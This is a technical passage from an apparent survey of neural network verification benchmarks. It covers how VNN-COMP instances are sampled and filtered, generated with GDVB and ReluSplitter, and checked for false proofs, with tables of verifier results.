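| NeuralSAT | 8 | 12 | 0 | 33% | 61% |
| PyRAT | 10 | 5 | 1 | 27% | 75% |
| SuperSimple | 7 | 2 | 2 | 18% | 52% |

No tool solved the remaining 21 instances. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and SuperSimple each found 11 counterexamples, PyRAT found 10 and NeuralSAT found only 4. The number of proofs varied more, from 27 for α,β-CROWN to none for SuperSimple, which does no splitting.

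### Getting back to the full set

Survey researchers have a standard remedy for samples in which some groups are too large. They weight each group by its size in the population. For a verifier, the estimate is

share settled = sum over classes of (class's share of the full set) × (share of its sampled instances that the tool settled)

For example, timeouts make up 30% of the sample but should count for only 5%. The published figures give the number of timeouts for each network but not the sizes of the other three classes, so the last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that 88% of the tasks belong to the fast class and 7% to the two middle ones together. For α,β-CROWN this gives

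0.88 × 12/12 + 0.07 × 24/30 + 0.05 × 2/18 = 0.94

which is close to the 95.0% from the first run. All the other tools rise as well, and PyRAT moves ahead of NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT solved more of the slow instances and PyRAT more of the fast ones, and the fast ones are probably far more common. A user who wants to check ordinary test images would care about the weighted share. Someone with a list of images that have already defeated a quick check would learn more from the raw results.

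But the weighted figures are very rough. In the fast class, PyRAT solved three instances that NeuralSAT did not, and NeuralSAT solved one that PyRAT did not, so chance could easily explain the difference. PyRAT solved ten of the 12 instances in that class, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%, and the class has 88% of the weight. The benchmark takes most of its instances from classes where tools struggle, which leaves few for estimating performance on the typical image. A benchmark that was also meant to estimate typical performance would need more instances from the fast class. These add little running time, although under the competition's rules each one's full time limit counts towards the six hours.

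A careful calculation would also weight each network separately, because the raw score counts every sampled timeout equally. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had 1,433 timeouts, so each of its three sampled timeouts represents about 478 tasks. The wide network at 8/255 had 132 timeouts, so each sampled one represents 44.

### Whom the sampling favours

A reference verifier has an advantage on some of the instances selected using its results and a handicap on others, and weighting cannot remove these effects. This was true of BaBSR on the 2019 instances. Here, α,β-CROWN had already solved the 42 instances in the first three classes and failed on the 18 timeouts.

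In the competition, the sampling helped α,β-CROWN more than it hurt it. α,β-CROWN proved every property that any other tool proved, and its rivals gained only one instance from the timeouts, a counterexample that only Vibecheck found. α,β-CROWN also came first in the competition as a whole, so the sampling was not necessarily why it won on this benchmark. But its lead here is probably larger than it would be on a set chosen without it.

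NeuralSAT proved three instances from the 100-to-1,000-second class in about 14 seconds each, so a benchmark sorted by NeuralSAT's run times would have put them in a much easier class. It would also have included instances that NeuralSAT solves and α,β-CROWN does not, if there are any. This sample could contain such instances only among its 18 timeouts. Sorting the tasks by the fastest time of several verifiers would reduce the dependence on a single verifier, but would require running each one on all 60,000 tasks, or at least on a large random sample of them.

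## Filtering out easy and falsified images: the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark keeps a few instances from every class of difficulty. A simpler way to make a benchmark harder is to run one or two quick methods on the candidate images and drop every image they verify or falsify. The α,β-CROWN team did this for three image benchmarks in the 2026 competition.

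### What the filters remove

CIFAR-100 is a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two residual networks, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and 100 random test images for each. The TinyImageNet benchmark has one residual network and 200 images. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators ran plain CROWN on the CIFAR-100 candidates and dropped the images that it proved robust. They had also used CROWN's bounds to train these networks, so plain CROWN probably proves a large share of the images robust, and the filter removes them. About 18% of the remaining CIFAR-100 instances have known counterexamples, which the creators kept because they can expose a tool that reports false proofs. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way.

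The ViT benchmark uses vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. These computations involve several kinds of nonlinearity besides ReLU, which makes proofs difficult, so the team kept the two networks small. One has two layers and the other three, and each has about 70,000 parameters, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 million for the residual networks. The images come from CIFAR-10, and ε is 1/255. The team dropped images that a CROWN-like method easily proves. For this benchmark, it also dropped images for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts finds a counterexample. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

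The team's 2021 trial on ResNet-2B at ε = 2/255 indicates roughly how many images such filters can remove. The table divides the CIFAR-10 test images into four groups.

| Group | Share of test images | CROWN filter only | CROWN and PGD filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 30.75% | dropped | dropped |
| Refuted by PGD | 14.43% | kept | dropped |
| Proved by CROWN | 26.88% | dropped | dropped |
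| Undecided | 27.94% | kept | kept |

The CROWN filter alone would leave 42% of the images, and a third of those would have counterexamples. Adding the second filter would remove that third and leave 28% of the images, which a tool could verify or falsify only with better bounds, a better attack or a search.

### Dropping instances that every tool solves

Suppose tool A solves 92 of 100 instances and tool B solves 84, with 80 solved by both. If the author drops those 80, A solves 12 of the remaining 20 and B solves 4. A still leads by eight instances, but its lead grows from 8 percentage points to 40. The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scores the others in proportion, so B's score would fall from 91 to 33.

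Dropping c instances that both tools solved from a set of n multiplies the difference between the tools' percentages by n/(n − c). This makes the difference easier to see, but it adds no evidence that the tools differ. A solved 12 instances that B did not, and B solved 4 that A did not. A sign test uses only those 16 instances and gives p = 0.08 with or without the other 80.

Filtering helps most when new instances replace the dropped ones. If the author screens 500 images of the same kind instead of 100 and keeps the 100 that pass the filter, tool A should solve about 60 and tool B about 20. A difference that large would leave practically no doubt about which tool is better on such images.

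Screening is especially worthwhile because of the competition's six-hour cap. All three filtered benchmarks allow 100 seconds per instance, so 200 instances take up 5.6 hours and every easy image takes the place of a harder one. Screening does not count towards the cap. The α,β-CROWN team did it beforehand, using a graphics processor because the CIFAR-100 networks are large.

### SuperSimple on filtered and unfiltered images

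Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate modern verifiers. It uses a PGD attack and CROWN bounds without splitting. These are nearly the same methods as the filters use, so SuperSimple should do badly on filtered benchmarks and better on others. The 2026 results fit this.

For comparison, the CORA benchmark comes from the team at the Technical University of Munich that develops the verifier of the same name. The team describes no filter for easy or falsified images. The benchmark uses one architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons, and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, one network was trained in the ordinary way and two were trained with methods meant to make proofs easier. To encourage fast verification, the team set a time limit of only about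 30 seconds for each of the 180 instances.

Each cell of the table gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Tool | CORA, of 180 | CIFAR-100, of 200 | TinyImageNet, of 200 | ViT, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 25 / 127 | 127 / 33 | 139 / 38 | 123 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 25 / 127 | 125 / 33 | 139 / 39 | 111 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 24 / 127 | 104 / 33 | 100 / 36 | 63 / 0 |
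| PyRAT | 24 / 126 | 88 / 31 | 75 / 35 | 70 / 0 |
| Bright | 23 / 126 | 89 / 33 | 104 / 36 | not entered |
| SuperSimple | 21 / 126 | 0 / 33 | 0 / 35 | 0 / 0 |
| n2v | 19 / 126 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 35 | 20 / 0 |
| ACT | 2 / 4 | 35 / 14 | 0 / 0 | 200 / 0 |

SuperSimple scored 96.7 on CORA, 20.6 on CIFAR-100 and 19.7 on TinyImageNet. The first seven tools in the table all scored between 95 and 100 on CORA, but between 20 and 100 on CIFAR-100.

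SuperSimple's attack supplied 126 of its 147 answers on CORA. The verifier nnenum proved 21 instances, as many as SuperSimple, but found only one counterexample and scored 14.5. Tools falsified 127 of CORA's 180 instances, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a tool has a working attack. Some of the counterexamples may be the original images, if the team did not remove those that a network misclassifies.

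Besides the filters, the benchmarks differ in their networks: the CORA networks are much smaller and have 10 classes instead of 100 or 200. The values of ε presumably differ too, but Ladner and colleagues give one only for ViT. Applying the filters to the CORA results is a fairer test because it keeps the networks and ε fixed. Without the 127 falsified instances, 53 remain. The best tools prove 25 of these and SuperSimple proves 21, for a score of 84. If the CROWN filter then removed all 21 of SuperSimple's proofs, SuperSimple's score would fall to zero, and the filters alone would be enough to produce the collapse. Plain CROWN might prove fewer than 21, however, since SuperSimple also optimises the slopes.

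These filters would not turn CORA into a good benchmark, though. Assuming that the best tools also proved the 21 instances that SuperSimple proved, they would solve only four of the remaining 32, and no tool would solve most of the other 28. A filter improves a benchmark only if enough instances are too hard for a quick method but can still be solved by some tool within the time limit.

Another likely reason SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet is that it ran without a graphics processor and may have run out of time on such large networks. The team removed images that plain CROWN proves, but CROWN with optimised slopes should prove a few more. α,β-CROWN, which builds on the same bounding library as SuperSimple, finished several TinyImageNet proofs in under four seconds, so these proofs probably needed little or no splitting. With better hardware, SuperSimple would probably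 have scored somewhat higher.

### Counterexamples as a check on proofs

Dropping falsified images makes false proofs harder to detect, a problem that comparing scores does not reveal. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. They accept a proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample, so they cannot penalise a false proof on a benchmark without counterexamples.

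A broken program that reported every instance as verified without examining it would gain 10 points for each instance where no tool found a counterexample and lose 150 for each of the others. It would break even if tools found counterexamples for one instance in 16, or 6.25%. The share on CIFAR-100 is well above that, so the program would lose points there.

A more realistic fault is an error in a tool's bounds that makes every proof succeed, while its attack works normally. The next table gives the points for both faults, assuming the tool's attack finds the same counterexamples as SuperSimple's. In the table, an instance counts as falsified only if the most successful tool found a counterexample.

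| Benchmark | Instances with known counterexamples | Always "verified" | Attack first, then "verified" | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 127 | −18,520 | 1,640 | 1,520 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | −3,280 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| TinyImageNet | 39 | −4,240 | 1,360 | 1,780 |
| ViT | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

On CIFAR-100, the tool with the broken bounds would beat every legitimate entrant, because its attack would find all 33 counterexamples before the faulty bounds could produce a wrong answer. On TinyImageNet, SuperSimple's attack missed four counterexamples, and the broken tool would lose 600 points on them but still tie with NeuralSAT. Keeping falsified images therefore exposes broken tools with weak attacks, but catching those with stronger attacks requires counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss, which is why some benchmarks deliberately include hidden ones.

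Even easy counterexamples can be useful for checking other tools' proofs, as the previous year's competition showed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 190 proofs and no counterexamples for NNV on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. With only 200 instances, at least 19 of NNV's proofs contradict a counterexample.

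The organisers scored the competition twice, and NNV was penalised for this only when they allowed for rounding in checking counterexamples. With no tolerance, NNV came first on CIFAR-100. With a tolerance of one millionth, the organisers counted 19 incorrect results for NNV across the regular track, and α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 16 benchmarks, including CIFAR-100. Rounding is unlikely to explain NNV's incorrect proofs, because all 19 images would have to lie within about a millionth of the point where the answer changes. A likelier cause is a method NNV has for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, although Kaulen and colleagues do not say which benchmarks NNV used it on.

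If the α,β-CROWN team had removed the falsified images from CIFAR-100, NNV's 190 proofs would have looked like a breakthrough. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs and 12 counterexamples on the benchmark and received no penalties there.

### ACT's 200 proofs

The ViT benchmark has no such safeguard. Its authors warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers because most falsified images were removed. In 2026, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 instances as verified, followed by α,β-CROWN with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the full score, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5.

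This benchmark cannot show whether ACT's answers are right. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are sound, 123 of ACT's answers are right, but up to 77 others have no support from any other tool. The competition's run-time table also lists these instances as "unsat", but where only ACT answered, the label just repeats ACT's answer. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the result, and no later explanation was easy to find in early December 2026.

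There are several reasons to doubt ACT's ViT results. ACT took between about 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on every instance, including those on which α,β-CROWN needed a minute or failed. A tool that has to search usually takes longer on harder instances, as ACT did on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it took from about one second to 99. If ACT did not search on ViT, its bounds must have been much tighter than CROWN's on all 200 images. Its results on the other image benchmarks show no sign of such tight bounds, since it settled 49 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances and six of 180 CORA instances. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition, three on ACAS Xu and seven on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, though some of these could be due to invalid counterexamples instead of false proofs.

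But the answers may well be correct. The authors' attack with 1,000 restarts found no counterexample for any of these images, and neither did any tool in 2026, so perhaps all 200 instances are robust. ACT would then have given 200 correct answers even if its bounds were wrong. ACT also compares its computed bounds with the network's outputs on sampled inputs, which can reveal some errors. Its 35 proofs on CIFAR-100 could have been contradicted, but they drew no penalty.

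The images discarded from the ViT benchmark could be used to test ACT's soundness with little effort. An attack has already found counterexamples for many of them, and someone could run ACT on those with its own counterexample search switched off. ACT's bounds are unsound if it answers "verified" for even one. If it verified none, its ViT result would be much more credible, though still not certain.

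### Choosing a filter

In a competition with a fixed time budget, there is a strong case for removing images that a quick bound can verify. Removing falsified images is harder to justify, because they usually take a tool only seconds and provide the only direct evidence against a false proof. The usual reason for removing them is to leave room for instances that need a proof, but if falsified images are a minority of the benchmark, as on CIFAR-100, most of the room is still left.

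How hard a filter makes a benchmark also depends on how the filter's method compares with current verifiers. Plain CROWN could not easily prove any image in the ViT benchmark, but α,β-CROWN now proves at least 22 of the first 100 instances in under 1.5 seconds each, so the benchmark still contains many easy instances for a current verifier. Like selection by a reference verifier, the filter may also disadvantage some tools, in this case those that rely on CROWN-like bounds.

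A filtered benchmark makes verifying ordinary images look harder than it is. On CORA, SuperSimple settled 82% of the instances without a graphics processor or any splitting, and the best tools settled 84%. A user with similar networks might reasonably choose SuperSimple, but couldn't tell from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results that it might be enough.

The share of filtered instances that a tool proves also doesn't measure how robust a network is, because the filter removes different numbers of images from different networks. In the 2021 trial at ε = 1/255, CROWN proved 57% of test images for ResNet-2B and 23% for ResNet-4B, while 5% were undecided for ResNet-2B and 46% for ResNet-4B. Suppose that a stronger verifier then proves 40% of the undecided images for ResNet-2B and 60% for ResNet-4B. ResNet-4B would be ahead by 60% to 40% on a benchmark with both filters, but ResNet-2B would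 be ahead by 59% to 51% over the whole test set.

Benchmark authors can prevent this misreading by publishing how many images they screened for each network and how many each filter removed. Readers could then add the removed images back to the counts and estimate the result for the whole test set without rerunning the easy instances.

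## Generating new instances from old ones: GDVB and ReluSplitter

A filter can only choose among instances that already exist. On the CORA benchmark, for example, removing the easy instances would have left mostly ones that no tool could solve. In that case, a benchmark author can make new instances from old ones. GDVB does this by training altered versions of a network, which changes almost everything about the problem. ReluSplitter instead rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify.

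### Seven factors and a covering array

In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) start from a "seed", an existing network with a property to verify, and vary the factors that affect verifiers. To find these factors, they ran small trials on MNIST, changing one factor at a time. In one trial, they spread 16, 64 or 256 neurons over four layers, trained each network ten times and measured how long a verifier took on 100 robustness properties.

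All nine factors tested affected at least one verifier, but not all verifiers alike. A larger ε slowed down ReLuplex, an early complete verifier, but not Neurify. Changing the number of input pixels changed how many instances BaB, a branch-and-bound tool, could decide, but made no difference to ReLuplex. A benchmark that varies only one of these factors can therefore favour a tool simply because that factor doesn't affect it.

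GDVB varies seven factors, most of them as a percentage of the seed's value:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Total number of neurons | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| Number of fully connected layers | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| Number of input pixels | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| Range of values of each input | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
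| Size of the perturbation ε | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| Image at the centre of the box | five training images |

Xu and colleagues left out the type of neuron, because only one family of verifiers in their study could handle anything but ReLU.

The levels allow 5⁵ × 6² = 112,500 combinations, far too many to run. GDVB therefore uses a covering array, a much smaller selection in which every level of one factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Xu and colleagues give a small example with three factors at two levels each. Four problems are enough, instead of eight:

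| Problem | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of levels. (The Latin square of nine networks described earlier is also a covering array.) But the array has no network with all three factors at 50%, so tests on it would miss an effect that occurs only there. The cause of an effect can also be unclear. If problems 1 and 4 turned out harder than 2 and 3, the reason might be the extra fully connected layers or an interaction between the other two factors. GDVB can instead cover every combination of levels for three or more factors, but this requires more problems.

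Some combinations make no sense, such as a network with no layers, and the author has to exclude them. Others are possible but impractical. For example, without convolutional layers to shrink the image, the fully connected layers become so large that the network is hard to train.

### Training the altered networks

One of the two seeds was DAVE-2, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has five convolutional layers, four fully connected layers and 82,668 ReLU neurons. The seed property allows every input value to change by up to 0.02 and requires the predicted angle to stay within 5 degrees of the original. To build problem 3 of the table, GDVB removes two randomly chosen fully connected layers, then shrinks the remaining layers to about half their size, leaving 41,334 neurons.

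GDVB trains new weights for the new network by distillation, which means the network learns to reproduce the seed network's outputs. After each pass through the training data, GDVB measures accuracy on separate validation images, and it keeps the weights that scored highest. Xu and colleagues trained each network five times with different random seeds, and they added exclusions when a network's accuracy failed to come close to the seed network's. They do not list the accuracies of the finished networks, so a reader cannot check how similar they are.

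### Nine verifiers on two seeds

The other seed was an MNIST classifier, MNISTConvBig, with 48,074 neurons. GDVB produced 30 problems from it and 44 from DAVE-2. Nine verifiers had four hours for each problem. Four of the verifiers are versions of ERAN, which uses different geometric shapes to bound a network's outputs. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved, averaged over the five trainings, with standard deviations.

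| Verifier | MNISTConvBig, of 30 | DAVE-2, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 ± 1.1 | 19.2 ± 2.6 |
| ERAN, DeepPoly | 21.0 ± 0.9 | 18.4 ± 2.2 |
| ERAN, RefinePoly | 12.6 ± 1.0 | 10.2 ± 1.8 |
| ERAN, DeepZono | 11.4 ± 0.5 | 7.2 ± 1.9 |
| ERAN, RefineZono | 10.2 ± 0.4 | 5.8 ± 2.1 |
| Planet | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 1.6 |
| ReLuplex | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 1.0 |
| BaB | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| BaBSB | 0 | 0 |

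Only Planet and ReLuplex swap ranks between the two seeds, even though one seed classifies digits (MNIST) and the other steers a car (DAVE-2). Planet solved more than twice as many MNIST problems as ReLuplex, a lead much larger than the variation between trainings. On DAVE-2, ReLuplex solved one more problem than Planet. That difference is about one standard error, so ReLuplex may not be better there.

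Xu and colleagues then looked at which problems each tool had solved. On DAVE-2, ReLuplex appeared to do better than Planet on small networks with only fully connected layers, and Planet appeared to do better on networks with convolutional layers or more neurons. That would explain why their ranking depends on the benchmark. But the evidence is weak, since ReLuplex and Planet each solved only about four of the 44 problems.

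The comparison between versions of ERAN is based on more data. RefinePoly adds a more precise but slower analysis to DeepPoly, and it solved far fewer problems within the time limit. Xu and colleagues found that the refined versions performed worse as the number of layers grew. They point out that a benchmark with few fully connected layers might not have revealed this, and that many verifiers get similar scores if all the networks have fewer than 1,000 neurons.

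Training the networks took 24 hours for MNIST and 158 for DAVE-2, while running the verifiers took 402 and 772 hours. Verification therefore still takes up most of the time needed for a varied benchmark. Running jobs in parallel cut the total to 4.9 hours for MNIST and 7.9 for DAVE-2.

The covering array gives unusual combinations about as much weight as common ones, because it is meant to show where a tool fails. A score on the resulting set therefore does not estimate how often the tool succeeds in practice.

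### Ninety hard problems from one MNIST network

Varied problems are not necessarily difficult. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) needed problems that require a long search, because their new verifier, VeriStable, was designed to speed up searching. They therefore combined GDVB with a filter in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*.

Duong and colleagues started from an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. GDVB turned it into 38 networks and 16 robustness properties with different images and values of ε, which gave 608 problems. They ran two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, on each problem for 200 seconds and removed every problem that either of them solved. They named the remaining 90 problems (15%) MNIST_GDVB.

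For 39 of the 90 instances, no tool in the study found an answer within the full limit of 900 seconds, and Duong and colleagues left these out of the comparison. The other 51 are all provable. The next table compares the results with those on five older competition benchmarks, again counting only instances whose answer is known. One of the five, mnistfc, also consists of fully connected MNIST networks.

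| Tool | Solved on five older benchmarks, of 529 | Proved on mnistfc, of 56 | Proved on MNIST_GDVB, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStable | 528 | 55 | 48 |
| α,β-CROWN | 525 | 56 | 40 |
| NeuralSAT | 502 | 36 | 4 |
| MN-BaB | 436 | 36 | 20 |

NeuralSAT does much better than MN-BaB on the older benchmarks and matches it in proofs on mnistfc, but MN-BaB proved five times as many problems as NeuralSAT on MNIST_GDVB. The filter cannot explain this reversal, because it put MN-BaB at a disadvantage by removing the problems that MN-BaB solved quickly and keeping those that only NeuralSAT might have solved quickly.

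VeriStable's lead over α,β-CROWN is harder to interpret, because here the filter favoured VeriStable. It removed every problem that α,β-CROWN solved quickly, but not those that only VeriStable might have solved quickly. On the older benchmarks, the two tools perform practically equally.

The set was more clearly useful for measuring what each part of VeriStable contributes. NeuralSAT, which VeriStable extends, proved four problems. It proved six with an added step that detects neurons that have become stable during the search, 14 when it instead searched several cases in parallel, and 38 with both changes. Restarting unpromising searches as well brought the number to 48. These differences would have been hard to see on the older benchmarks, where NeuralSAT already solved 95% of the instances. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, uses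 a similar set for CIFAR-10, with 60 provable instances on 42 networks.

### Splitting one neuron into two

GDVB's networks are new, so nobody knows in advance whether their properties hold. Generating the networks also takes training data and computing time. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, avoid both problems with ReluSplitter, which changes a network's structure but not the function it computes. It needs no training and takes less than five seconds per instance.

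ReluSplitter looks for neurons that are on for every input in the box and so give a verifier no trouble. Let z be the neuron's value before the ReLU, and choose a number τ between the lowest and highest value that z can take. ReluSplitter replaces the neuron with two new ones, and a third in an added layer that merges them:

a = ReLU( p(z − τ) )

b = ReLU( −q(z − τ) )

merged output = ReLU( a/p − b/q + τ )

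Here p and q are any positive numbers. If z is at least τ, then b is zero and a/p equals z − τ, so the sum inside the last ReLU is z. If z is below τ, then a is zero and −b/q equals z − τ, so the sum is again z. The merged neuron therefore gives the same output as the original. But a and b are both unstable, because z can lie on either side of τ.

In the example that Li and Nguyen work through, the neuron has z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. So z lies between 3 and 7, and the neuron is always on. They choose τ = 4.5 and set p and q to 1. Three inputs show how the parts add up:

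| x₁, x₂ | z | a | b | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 3 |
| 2, 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
| 4, 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 0 + 4.5 = 7 |

The full example has two other neurons, both already unstable. Splitting the stable one raises the number of unstable neurons from two to four, and the number of on-off patterns to consider from 4 to 16. At least four of the 16 can never occur, because a and b are never on together. A verifier that doesn't rule these out may spend time checking them.

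A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, so ReluSplitter has to use one τ for all of a filter's positions. It picks the τ that makes as many of them as possible unstable. For each neuron that it does not split, ReluSplitter includes a neuron in the added layer that passes the output on unchanged.

### Why the same function becomes harder

To see the effect on a proof, suppose the neuron above outputs the correct class's score and the rival class scores x₁ + x₂, which is z − 1. The margin is then exactly 1 for every input.

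CROWN proves this immediately for the original network. Both scores are linear functions of the inputs, and subtracting one from the other leaves 1. After the split, CROWN has to replace the two unstable neurons with lines. Its usual choice is z − 4.5 as a lower limit for a, and the upper limit for b is 0.375(7 − z). The lower limit for the margin becomes

(z − 4.5) − 0.375(7 − z) + 4.5 − (z − 1) = 0.375z − 1.625

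At z = 3 this is −0.5, so the proof fails, although the network computes the same function as before. The best possible choice of lines gives a limit of 0.0625, which is just enough for the proof. Treating z above and below 4.5 as separate cases makes both neurons linear again and restores the exact value of 1, but verifying the original network did not require this kind of search.

The rewrite does not affect interval bounds. With a between 0 and 2.5 and b between 0 and 1.5, the merged neuron lies between 3 and 7, the same range as before. Interval bounds give a margin of −3 for both versions because they ignore the link between the two scores. The rewrite can thus only remove precision that a tool already had, and methods that track linear relations can lose the most.

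### How much slower the verifiers became

Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on instances from older benchmarks that were solvable within one or two minutes. They rewrote the first ReLU layer of each network and tripled the time limit. Because size alone might make a network slower to verify, they also built a control version of each instance with the same number of added neurons, but with p, q and τ set to avoid extra instability.

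The table gives each time as a multiple of the original instance's time, counting a timeout as the full time limit. The oval21 row covers 86 instances, more than the 30 in the 2021 competition. The last benchmark consists of residual networks for CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Tool | Control, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnistfc (41 instances) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 1.1 | 12.6 | 150 |
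| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 66 |
| | nnenum | 1.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 55 |
| | Marabou | 0.8 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| oval21 (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 26 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 46 |
| SRI ResNet (67) | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 186 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 79 |

On a benchmark of small aircraft-control networks, the effect was weaker. Marabou took 2.8 times as long on average, and α,β-CROWN showed no slowdown.

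The medians are much lower than the means, so the rewrite affects many instances only slightly and a few enormously. Li and Nguyen explain that most of the time on very easy instances goes to starting the program and loading files, which a harder network hardly affects. They also gave α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT 20 minutes for each of the 55 rewritten oval21 and SRI ResNet instances on which one of them had timed out, but only seven became solvable.

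Average slowdown is a poor basis for ranking the tools. On mnistfc, α,β-CROWN has the worst average and Marabou a fairly good one, even though Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 rewritten instances and α,β-CROWN on only three. Under a limit of 360 seconds, an instance that originally took one second can appear up to 360 times slower, but one that took 100 seconds can appear at most 3.6 times slower. A tool that was fast on the originals can therefore get a far higher average than a slow tool that fails more often.

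By the number of instances solved, NeuralSAT came first on mnistfc with all 41, followed by nnenum with 40, α,β-CROWN with 38 and Marabou with 28. All four had solved every original, so the rewrite revealed a difference that the original benchmark could not show. On oval21 the order of the first and third changes, as NeuralSAT timed out on many rewritten instances that α,β-CROWN verified. (Nguyen is also one of NeuralSAT's developers.)

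### Difficulty belongs partly to the file

These results show that difficulty depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. The rewrite did not change the network's accuracy or any image's critical epsilon, but Marabou's share of solved mnistfc instances fell from 100% to 68%.

The control versions, which add no instability, support the same conclusion. Marabou was about a quarter faster on the mnistfc controls than on the originals. α,β-CROWN timed out on some SRI ResNet controls, although it solved both the original and destabilised versions efficiently. Apparently a harmless change of layout can help or hinder a particular program.

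However, this difficulty may not last. The two new neurons have weights that are exact negative multiples of each other, so a tool could find and merge such pairs before verification starts. The rewritten instances would then be about as easy for that tool as the originals. ReluSplitter therefore measures how well a tool handles the extra neurons when it does not merge them first.

The competition has since adopted the method. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark contains selected instances from four older benchmarks, including mnistfc and oval21, along with their rewritten versions. The time limit is three times as long for the rewritten versions. Two tools solved all 120 instances, and SuperSimple, which does not split cases, solved 52.

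The wide gap fits the calculation above, in which a proof that took a single pass before the rewrite may need a search after it. But the total mixes original and rewritten instances, and some of the originals probably need a search too. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. Separate totals for original and rewritten instances would show how much of the gap is due to the rewrite. Despite the added instability, the benchmark is already too easy to distinguish between the two best tools.

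### Are such instances too artificial?

One objection is that nobody would train a network with such pairs of neurons. A tool could do badly on these networks and still be the best choice for every network people use, and developers might spend their time on a problem that exists only in benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues defend GDVB's generated problems by arguing that each one inherits its structure from a seed that represents a real use. This is reasonable for the DAVE-2 problems, whose networks are still trained to steer a car. The argument is weaker for the most extreme combinations, such as a version with a fifth of the pixels and no convolutional layers, which an engineer would have little reason to build.

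Li and Nguyen do not address the objection directly. They argue that many existing instances are either too easy or unsolvable, and that ReluSplitter's rewrite fills the gap while guaranteeing the same correct answer. They also value it as a stress test. The verifier nnenum crashed on some rewritten instances but not on the originals or controls, which points to a bug that ordinary benchmarks had not exposed and that is worth fixing even if such networks are unlikely.

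People also rewrite networks for ordinary reasons. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks with several parallel paths. Many tools accept only a single sequence of layers, so the benchmark's author combined the paths into one large network in which most weights are zero. This gave the verifiers a different problem without changing the function the network computes. Sensitivity to how a network is written is therefore a practical concern, even if ReluSplitter's particular pairs are not.

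The objection does apply to using the slowdowns as forecasts. A 12.6-fold slowdown on rewritten mnistfc instances does not predict how long α,β-CROWN will take on a new network from an ordinary training run. The instances are better suited to comparing one tool's performance on two versions of a problem that differ in a single property.

Such pairs can also reveal errors. If a tool verifies one version and finds a valid counterexample for the other, its proof must be wrong, even if the correct answer was not known beforehand. Li and Nguyen found no such contradictions. But a tool with faulty bounds could wrongly verify both versions and pass the test. The rewrite guarantees only that both versions have the same correct answer, which somebody still has to establish.

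## Instances whose correct answer is known: SoundnessBench and VeriStress-GT

A dataset gives the correct class of each image, but nobody knows in advance whether a given network is robust around that image. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false "verified" result can therefore go unnoticed.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened in the 2023 competition. No participant found a counterexample in the filtered ViT benchmark, and Marabou reported every instance as verified. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

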